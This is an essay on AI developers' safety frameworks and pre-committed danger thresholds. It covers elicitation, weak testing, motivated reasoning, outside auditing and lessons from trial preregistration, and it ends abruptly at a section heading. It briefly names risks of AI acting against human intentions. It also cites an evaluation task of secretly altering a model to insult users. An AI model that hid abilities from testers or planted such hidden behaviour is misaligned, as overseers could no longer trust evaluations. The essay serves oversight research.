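# Danger thresholds fixed in advance as a check on AI developers' judgment of their own models

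## Why a developer's judgment of its own model needs a check

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which abilities would make one of its models dangerous and what the developer will do if a model turns out to have them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of the most capable general-purpose models have published such frameworks since 2023. The frameworks cover a few very large harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body that includes all three companies, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves faster than anyone can govern.

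The company that writes the framework also trains the model, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release. Concluding that the model is dangerous would hurt its own business. Fixing the threshold in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis before they see its data, should limit how far the company can bend its judgment afterwards. Whether it does depends in practice on wording, evidence and access.

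### Who can test an unreleased model

Until a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it only with the developer's permission. Employees can test it at every stage of training, and with its safety restrictions removed, for as long as the schedule allows. In the United States, CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department, tests whether unreleased models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It does so under agreements that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as voluntary. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that a 2026 executive order told several agencies to draw up another voluntary scheme, in which developers could submit a model up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that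 the White House had finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it.

Government testers can lose access to models, or some of their independence. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House wanted an American review first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By November, staff at the American government's testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, a change that *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) presented as a threat to the centre's independence.

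Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research depend even more directly on the companies. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection to it, with a usage cap too low for large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these limits to companies granting access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." A tester who needs continued access therefore has a reason to go easy on the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal testing, before outside checks usually begin.

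### What a finding of danger costs

A developer that finds a danger may have to delay the launch, build and run extra safeguards, or sell to fewer customers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a meeting where the safety team wants more testing, but the company has already promised delivery and reserved computing capacity, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma advises boards to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, arguing that a company with no money set aside for a pause has already biased the decision toward launching.

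Anthropic disclosed some of these pressures in its October 2026 prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand. The company also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

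The main worry about delaying a model is probably losing ground to rivals, which is harder to recover from than the loss of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, enough to cover many delays. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz treats this as a poor result that followed a period in which its models had slipped against its rivals'. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and wants any slowdown to bind the whole industry. A company in this position can reason that its own delay would make nobody safer because a rival would release a similar model anyway. This reasoning is harder to guard against than greed because it may be true.

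### One threshold, step by step

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer describes this level before any model reaches it. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might write that it will act if a model can significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and deploy such weapons.

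The developer cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so it runs substitute tests, called evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sorts the common approaches into three kinds. The least demanding compares the new model's scores on standard biology questions with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. A more demanding kind tests for a bottleneck skill, one that novices lack and experts think an attacker would need, such as working out why a virology experiment has failed. The most realistic kind simulates part of the process. Novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work, some with the model's help and some with ordinary online resources, and the testers compare the two groups' success.

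Tests of a model's dangerous abilities depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model trained for public release will refuse many questions about dangerous viruses, and these refusals hide its abilities. Attackers can often get past refusals with trick prompts or a little extra training. Careful testers therefore use a version that rarely refuses, give it the tools an attacker would have, and vary their prompts.

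If novices using the model still do far worse than a specialist at a necessary step, the developer may conclude that this step is still a bottleneck. It has then ruled out the capability, meaning it has shown that the model is below the threshold. If it cannot show this, some frameworks treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Next come safeguards, which limit harm from a capable model. They include refusals, user monitoring, access limits, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

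The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the capability thresholds that developers use with two alternatives. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but some small models are dangerous and some large ones are harmless. A limit on risk itself, stated as the probability and size of a harm, would come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate those probabilities reliably for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise, but they require someone to judge what a model can do.

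### Motivated reasoning without lying

Motivated reasoning is the tendency, even among honest people, to judge evidence more leniently when it supports the conclusion they want. Every step in the biology example involves choices that competent people could defend in more than one way, and a team that hopes to release its model will tend to find the convenient choice reasonable. The expectation that this happens at AI companies is based on their incentives and the room for judgment in the tests, not on a measurement of anyone's bias.

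Choosing the tests already requires a good deal of judgment. Simulations with human novices are so expensive that the Forum doubts a company could run one for every model, so somebody has to decide when a cheaper test is enough. A company may also test for the wrong bottleneck, since a model that cannot invent a new pathogen might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute lists freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the advantages of independent testers.

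Testers must also decide when to stop, since they can always try another prompt or tool. Stopping is easier when the score looks reassuring. If a high score alarms the company, someone will probably look for a flaw in the test. Each of these checks may be sound, but making them only after an alarming score biases the results.

The standard of proof matters at least as much. In a hypothetical trial, twenty novices attempt an exercise with the model and twenty without it. Six of those with the model finish, against three of those without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but with groups this small, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with the model to about 40 points higher. A team that asks whether the trial proves the model dangerous will answer no, and so will a team that asks whether it proves the model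 safe. Both answers are honest readings of the same data, so whether the model is released depends on which team the company listens to.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind a finding of safety. These include the assumptions that the company has thought of all the serious threats, that its substitute tasks are good proxies for the real ones, and that it has elicited the model's abilities well enough. They argue that many of these assumptions cannot yet be justified well. A sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), examines the premise used to rule out danger, which is that a model that does not show an ability in tests probably cannot do harm with it.

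*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of underestimating their models through weak elicitation, and of usually not explaining why results that often look strong should count as evidence of safety. This is one critic's reading, and the poor explanations could come from haste as easily as from wishful thinking. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this is a large part of why it is difficult to rely on a developer's judgment.

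The Forum recommends that companies separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it, to make the assessment more objective. But the assessors still give their findings to someone responsible for the business. At Anthropic, Sharma notes, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for a model.

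### Five questions to ask of a threshold

A published threshold can leave all of this room or close off much of it, depending on the answers to five questions.

1. What ability does the developer name? "Significantly help" is elastic, and a company can stretch it after seeing the results. A list of the particular steps that a novice could complete with the model gives less room.

2. How will the developer measure it? A framework can fix the tests, the passing score and the amount of elicitation beforehand, or it can leave them to experts who will look at the results later. In early 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the open questions. Companies had by then been publishing thresholds for more than a year.

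3. Who sees the evidence? It may stay with the testing team and senior management, or go to the board, a government, an outside evaluator bound to secrecy, or the public. A summary that the company wrote is weaker evidence than the results themselves.

4. What must follow? Crossing a capability threshold usually leads to a second decision, about whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, asks whether "safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk". A company can therefore admit that a model has crossed the line and release it anyway, on the strength of another judgment of its own.

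5. Who may change the rule, and when? Understanding of these risks improves, and a framework that nobody could amend would soon be enforcing old mistakes. An amendment made before anyone has tested a model is very different from one made when the results are in. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, a provision that lets the developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum found versions of it at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2025.

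### Reading a rule and verifying its use

Publishing a rule has some value, even for people without access to the model. They can look up the ability the rule describes and the response the company promises, compare this year's edition with last year's, or notice that the company has released a model without a report it had said it would publish.

Verifying that the company applied its rule properly takes much more information. Suppose the threshold in the biology example is a specialist's score on a virology test, and the company reports that its model scored well below it. A reader can confirm that the reported score is below the threshold, but not whether the team tested a version of the model that refused half the questions. To check that, an outsider would need the transcripts, details of the version tested and of the elicitation effort, and any results the company left out.

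Companies have good reasons not to publish all this, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a virus would itself be dangerous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, conclude that transparency alone cannot justify trust, and that outsiders are right to doubt companies "checking their own homework". They propose auditors with secure access to confidential material. At present, they write, outside assessors who see such material mostly work under private contracts, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Evaluators, in turn, have to keep their test questions secret from developers, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats protecting both sides'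 secrets as a single problem that outside evaluation has to solve.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

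A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and drug companies do not make the final judgment on their own trials. It supports a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would license independent organisations to verify AI companies' work. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, but the risks of their models are harder to measure. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. An independent verifier of AI models would not share the developer's motives but would have to rely on the same uncertain tests.

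## Before 2023: what other fields learned from fixing criteria in advance

Long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks, economists, medical researchers and psychologists had studied how people judge results in which they have a stake. One remedy is pre-commitment, which means binding oneself to a criterion and a response before knowing the result. It is meant to address two problems. Someone who already knows a result can choose a standard that suits it, and someone who chose a good standard in advance may still not want to act on it once the result is known. Publishing the plan helps a good deal with the first problem and much less with the second.

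### Choosing the test after seeing the results

If a test misses the danger in a dangerous model one time in five, a company that names the test in advance, runs it once and accepts the result will wrongly clear such a model 20% of the time. If the company instead runs five such tests, with independent errors, and decides which was the best measure after seeing all the results, it can clear the model whenever at least one test misses the danger. The chance that all five catch it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the company could clear a dangerous model 67% of the time, even though each test is as accurate as before.

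The company could instead have promised to treat the model as dangerous if any one of the five tests raised an alarm. It would then clear the dangerous model only if all five tests missed, about once in 3,000 times. But harmless models set off alarms too. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time. A sensible company might choose a rule somewhere in between, but it has to choose before the results are in. Otherwise, a reader who sees one reassuring test cannot tell how many others the company could have reported instead.

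The 67% figure is probably too high, because real tests of one model tend to miss the same things. If all five tests always did, the company would gain nothing by picking among them, and the error rate would stay at 20%.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that seeing the data can influence how researchers analyze it, even when they have no intention of fishing for a result. A team may run a single analysis and honestly believe it is the right one, even though they would have chosen another if the data had been different. Researchers can also check the results as they come in and stop collecting data once they have the answer they hoped for, much as a tester might stop trying new prompts when a model's score looks safe.

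### Heart trials before and after registration

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical trials, opened in 2000. Researchers enter a trial's primary outcome there, the one measure by which the trial will count as a success or a failure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials from before and after that date. The trials tested drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, and all were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

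None of the earlier trials had registered in advance, and all of the later ones had. But other things also changed around 2000, and the data cannot separate their effects from that of registration. Kaplan and Irvin checked some rival explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely cause, because nearly all trials of this size are published. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to show a benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

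A smaller finding in the same paper is better evidence. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a registered outcome, the researchers in those trials could have presented one of these benefits as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Although this doesn't prove that earlier researchers switched outcomes, it shows how often they would have had the chance.

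Psychologists use registered reports, which a journal reviews and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers. The data supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may come from scientists choosing the new format for ideas they doubt. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of it.

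A registered report fixes the research plan in advance, and it also weakens the researcher's incentive to find a positive result, because the journal will publish a disappointing one too. No AI developer has similar protection. A company that announces a danger in its own model still suffers the consequences of the announcement.

### A good plan that nobody wants to carry out

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can have good reason to abandon the best possible plan later, even if its goals haven't changed and it has learned nothing new. The paper's simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, but once houses are there, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees. If people believed a government's announcement that it would never protect the plain, they would build elsewhere. But they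 expect the government to change its mind once the houses exist, so they build them, and the government then protects them.

The mathematics is short. People make a decision, x₁, in the first period, partly by guessing the policy, π₂, that the government will choose in the second. A government that can fix π₂ in advance chooses the level at which

(effect of π₂ on welfare, with x₁ held fixed) + (effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on welfare) = 0.

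When the second period arrives, people have already made their decision, so the second term drops out and the government chooses the level at which the first term alone is zero. The two choices agree only if people ignored the expected policy or their response to it made no difference to welfare. Economists call this mismatch between the choices time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model,

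unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

where λ is a positive constant. If everyone expects stable prices, a government can reduce unemployment with some surprise inflation. But people learn to expect the surprise, and the country ends up with higher inflation and just as much unemployment. Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not to blame. The policymaker weighs the entire future correctly at every step and still does worse than one who had no choice.

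A developer's safety promise can have the same structure if other people act on it early. A legislature might put off a law, a researcher might accept a job, or a rival might make a similar promise. By then the company has already received much of the benefit of its promise, and keeping it is mostly a burden.

Kydland and Prescott's government never changes its mind about what it values, but people often do. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes choices in which people's preferences when they act differ from those they held beforehand. A traveller who knows that the late film will be tempting asks for a hotel room without a television, and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Schelling distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mood because the traveller is planning to frustrate a later wish, not to satisfy it as someone does when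 planning tonight's dinner.

An invented example shows why a company might break such a promise. A year before a launch, a firm values the harm it would avert by stopping a dangerous model at 30, and the loss from delay at 10. Stopping is worth 20, so the firm promises to stop. By launch day, customers are waiting and a rival has just released a model, so the firm now puts the loss from delay at 40. It still values the averted harm at 30, which makes stopping worth −10. The firm will keep its promise only if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than 10. If outsiders would notice a breach only one time in four, the penalty itself has to be more than 40 for the expected penalty to exceed 10.

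Whether the promise should be kept depends on why the firm's estimate of the cost of delay rose from 10 to 40. Perhaps the first estimate was careless and the firm has since learned what a delay costs, in which case the promise was a mistake. Or perhaps the increase comes from a passing temptation, like the traveller's late film, which the promise was meant to resist. The two cases look alike from outside, and a firm in the second will sincerely believe that it is in the first. The firm's figure of 30 for the harm may also be too low, because the cost of delay falls mainly on the firm while most of the harm would fall on other people.

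### Making a promise expensive to break

A quarter of a century before the lecture on self-command, Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* how people make such promises believable. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Any price above $16,000 would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds what the house is worth to them. The buyer's claim is now true, so the seller can only accept the offer or lose the sale.

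The seller can undo the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer. A commitment therefore binds only as long as the person who holds it refuses to waive it. In the later lecture, Schelling notes that American law enforces promises to other people but not promises to oneself, because whoever receives a promise can waive it: "The promise requires an addressee." A safety framework that a company writes, interprets and may amend is closer to a promise to oneself than to a contract. It becomes more like a contract when a customer, a regulator or a court gains the right to hold the company to it.

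When there is no forfeit, people can pledge their reputation instead. According to Schelling, this works only if the audience knows both the original promise and the final outcome. The terms should leave as little room for judgment as possible, because both sides will be looking for a way out when the time comes. They should also refer to things people can see, even if these are not what anyone cares about. For example, it is easier to penalise people for carrying weapons than for intending to use them.

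Schelling gives an example of a promise that fails these conditions. In 1950 the American agency distributing Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced that it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet set the basic amounts, which would take judgment, so nobody could have worked out afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut. This made the announcement hard to believe. A threshold that depends on whether a model can "significantly help" an attacker has the same weakness.

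Schelling also doubts the value of a single critical point when danger grows gradually. Someone who threatens a drastic response will be reluctant to carry it out, and others know this. Threats of small penalties for small steps are easier to believe, and imposing the first few shows that the rest will follow. This counts against a framework whose only serious response is to halt development at one high threshold. Several lower thresholds, each with a modest response, would give a company the chance to show that it keeps its word.

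The philosopher Jon Elster sets a stricter standard for commitment. As Verbeek (2007) states it, people commit themselves when they act now to have fewer options later, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. A published framework removes none of a company's options and at most makes some of them less attractive. Elster also came to doubt that political bodies often bind themselves. The preface to Elster (2000), *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. A developer that publishes thresholds may likewise hope that they will become rules for its rivals. This hope need not be cynical, since a developer need not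 fear falling behind if the same rule binds everyone.

### What registration needed in order to work

Medical researchers who register a trial publicly commit to how they will judge it. This commitment constrains them only if four conditions are met, each of which has sometimes failed: the record is public and dated, it is specific enough to compare with the finished paper, someone makes that comparison, and the researchers declare what they changed.

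In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made registration before the trial a condition for considering a paper, and thousands of journals now claim to follow this policy (*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, 2023). For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues read every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of late 2015, 67 in all, and compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. In 58 of the trials, the paper had dropped outcomes, added new ones, or moved them between primary and secondary without declaring the change. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each contained on average more than five undeclared new outcomes.

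The team could catch these changes because registries keep dated entries, including earlier versions of entries that researchers later amended. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the 16 it accepted. Some editors defended the changes. *The New England Journal* told the team that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results. Switching outcomes usually had no consequences. Sometimes it led to a published letter, and in one case to a formal correction.

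Six weeks at five journals is a narrow sample, but larger surveys also find frequent changes. The 2023 review pooled 70 articles that had checked primary outcomes in more than 6,000 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy. That figure includes changes that researchers openly declared, so it is not a rate of misconduct. The review also mentions an experiment in which journals sent peer reviewers the registry information for the papers they were reviewing. This did not reduce the discrepancies, perhaps because nobody was made responsible for comparing the two.

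In psychology, Claesen and colleagues examined every article that carried a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. These articles came with 38 plans. For four of them, the researchers could not tell which document was the final plan, or could not find it where it was supposed to be. Another seven lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one declared every departure. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the article did not fully declare.

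Some of these departures are trivial, and a count treats a small change in sample size the same as a new statistical model. But Claesen and colleagues also gave authors the benefit of the doubt whenever a plan was too vague to contradict the paper. More recent work suggests the problem has lasted. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, covered 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that undeclared departures were frequent.

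Economics offers the clearest evidence that detail matters. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 through 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one crosses the line of statistical significance. Registered studies showed about as much p-hacking as unregistered ones, but those that had also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. Economists who write complete plans may be more careful in other ways too, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. Still, registration without a complete plan seems to have changed little, which suggests that a safety framework may also change little if it names a danger but leaves the test and the passing score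 for later.

### Changing a plan in the open

The usual objection to fixing criteria in advance is that a plan should not bind people who have learned more since they made it. A better method may appear halfway through a study, or the planned test may turn out not to work. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 54% of respondents who had never preregistered a study worried about losing flexibility.

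Defenders of preregistration reply that researchers may depart from a plan as long as they declare it. The COMPare team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper admitted the change, because there are often good reasons for one. Claesen and colleagues quote an example from a study that had planned to exclude participants who failed a certain check. The researchers also excluded four others who had plainly ignored the instructions, told readers that this was not in the plan, and reported that including the four would not have altered any result. An AI company that revises a threshold could likewise publish its model's result under both the old and the new wording, so that readers can see what each would have concluded.

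Researchers have some reason not to disclose departures from their plans, though. In the same survey, 45% of those without experience of preregistration feared that departing from a plan would damage a study's credibility, and 17% of those with experience said they had run into this problem. If critics treat every declared change as an admission of wrongdoing, people will make changes without declaring them or write plans too vague to need changing. Companies face the same temptation, since announcing an amendment attracts attention that they can avoid by interpreting a vague phrase generously.

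Declaring a change also does less good outside science. A reader who learns that a result was not part of the plan can give it less weight and wait for another team to repeat the study. But once a company releases an AI model, people can use or misuse it whatever they think of the company's reasons. The company would therefore have to declare a change to its danger thresholds before the release, early enough for someone to object.

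### Where AI thresholds differ from trials

The company that sponsors a drug trial does not run the registry, edit the journal or decide whether the drug may be sold. COMPare showed that the outsiders who do these jobs can be lazy, but they have powers that the sponsor lacks. An AI developer typically fills all three roles itself, and outsiders have no equivalent of a journal editor's power to reject a paper.

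Even with independent institutions, registration does not remove the sponsor's influence. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* found that, among registered heart trials with available results, 55% of those with industry funding succeeded on their primary measure, compared with 25% of the rest. Companies may back the treatments most likely to work, or design trials that are easier to pass. Registration limits what a sponsor can do with a trial's results, but the sponsor still chooses the trial. Kaplan and Irvin, who studied heart trials backed by a public agency, warn that their conclusions may not apply to industry, which includes all the AI developers.

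A drug company hopes to find an effect, and a trial that is too small or careless will probably miss it, so the company has a reason to run a good trial. But an AI developer testing for dangerous abilities hopes to find nothing, which gives it a reason to run a weak test. Preregistration was designed to stop people from finding effects that are not there, so a developer could preregister a weak test, follow the plan exactly, and honestly report that its model is safe. An advance plan for an AI model therefore has to specify how hard the testers will try, including a minimum number of attempts and the tools the model will have. It also has to require proof that the test can detect the ability in a model known to have it.

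Medicine has enough trials for auditors to calculate how often a study's primary outcome does not match the record. The rate is about a third, and auditors can establish it without deciding whether any one research team had a good excuse. Only a handful of companies make decisions about AI thresholds, and each makes only a few, so no comparable rate exists. Critics have to argue over each threshold change separately, while the company holds most of the evidence.

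## 2023 and 2024: the first published thresholds and the first admitted lapses

In October 2024, after 13 months under its own safety framework, Anthropic published a list of the rules it had broken. It judged every breach harmless and replaced several of the rules with more flexible ones. How much this matters depends on what Anthropic and its rivals had promised.

### If a model can do this, the developer must do that

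The promises followed a design by METR, the private evaluator then called ARC Evals. METR set it out in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), crediting much of the content to the researcher Paul Christiano. Under such a policy, a developer states which model abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying its models, or stop making them more capable, until the protections improve.

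METR wanted a policy that people could support whatever they thought of the danger. People who expected dangerous models soon could expect the policy to halt development soon, while those who thought the danger was remote could expect it to require little of companies beyond some testing. METR also wanted developers to let outsiders check that they were following the policy, and to avoid changing it in a "rushed or opaque way".

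Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, gave a worked example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He imagined an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

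Karnofsky meant his example to be clearer than a corporate policy, and it was, since none of the three leading companies put a figure on the attacker's chance of success.

METR and Karnofsky also discussed when a developer could set its commitments aside. If a cautious company paused, a reckless one might take the lead, so METR suggested a clause allowing a developer to continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's shorter sample wording would let a developer stop following its commitments if someone who did not follow them was close to building a more capable model.

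METR's clause is much harder to abuse, because few companies would want to tell a government that their product might cause a catastrophe. The shorter wording requires only a belief about a competitor, and in a close race a company can nearly always believe that one is about to overtake it.

### What the first thresholds named

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. All three companies worried about a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but described such a model in terms open to interpretation.

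Anthropic (2023) arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four grades for each kind of danger, from Low to Critical. A model reached High if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained seven thresholds, called critical capability levels. One was the ability to help a non-expert "significantly" in developing known biological threats.

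OpenAI at least defined who counted as an amateur. A company that wanted to release a model could still argue that the model's help was real but not "meaningful", and an outsider with the same test results could not prove the company wrong.

Anthropic was far more exact about autonomy, a model's ability to act for long periods without human help. It listed five computer tasks that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours each. They included adding a feature to a widely used programming library and secretly altering another AI model so that it insulted anyone who asked its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

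An outsider can work out how strict this rule is. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A model that failed nine attempts in ten would still pass at least three of the five tasks about 77% of the time, so a rule that required passing at least half would usually catch it. Nobody could do a similar calculation for the phrase "substantially increase".

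Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders, though, and expected them to "almost certainly change substantially". OpenAI called its own grades "speculative". Some of its definitions for autonomy and cyberattacks included numbers, such as at least halving the time an attacker needs for key tasks, but OpenAI offered many of these only as examples. Google DeepMind likewise gave tripling the rate at which algorithms improve as an example of how a model could "significantly accelerate" AI research.

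### How often to test, and with what

A developer that tests only finished models may discover that it has already built something dangerous. All three companies therefore planned to test at intervals measured in effective compute, which accounts for both the computing power used in training and improvements in method. A new model has four times the effective compute of an older one if matching the new model with the old methods would have taken about four times the computing power used to train the older one.

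Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It intended to design the tests to trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model narrowly passed one check, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be at least a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the dangerous level when Anthropic tested it again.

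Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, and to set the warning threshold a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. This left no margin, because a model just below the warning threshold at one test could reach the dangerous level by the next. OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled, and to act on forecasts as well as results.

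The calculation works only if a company can tell from a test score how close a model is to being dangerous. In biology, the companies did not yet have published tests to score. Anthropic was still developing its evaluations with outside experts, and Google DeepMind said it would define some. OpenAI printed a sample scorecard listing plausible experiments, such as comparing biology students who had a search engine and GPT with students who had only the search engine. But it gave the results as "X%" and "Y%", and the company had not yet decided what result would count as failing.

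### What an alarm would set in motion

Anthropic made the firmest promises. It would pause training if a model triggered a warning before the next level of security was ready. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately lock down its weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. It would release an ASL-3 model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get help from it with causing a catastrophe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

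During the pause, Anthropic would examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it decided so, and confirmed that the model was not close to the danger, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Tests can be flawed, but the policy called for this review only after an alarming result.

OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if the risk after safeguards was High or lower. A model rated High before safeguards could therefore still be released if OpenAI judged that its safeguards lowered the risk to Medium. Limiting release to trusted customers could count as a safeguard.

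Google DeepMind's framework set thresholds but left out most of what the company would do when a model reached them. It described several levels of security and of protection against misuse, but did not say which levels each threshold required. The company would write a response plan after a model had triggered a warning. If the necessary protections were not ready, it would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", which could mean designing a more precise test. It planned to match protections to thresholds in a later version and to have the framework in operation by early 2025.

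### Who would see the results and who could change the rules

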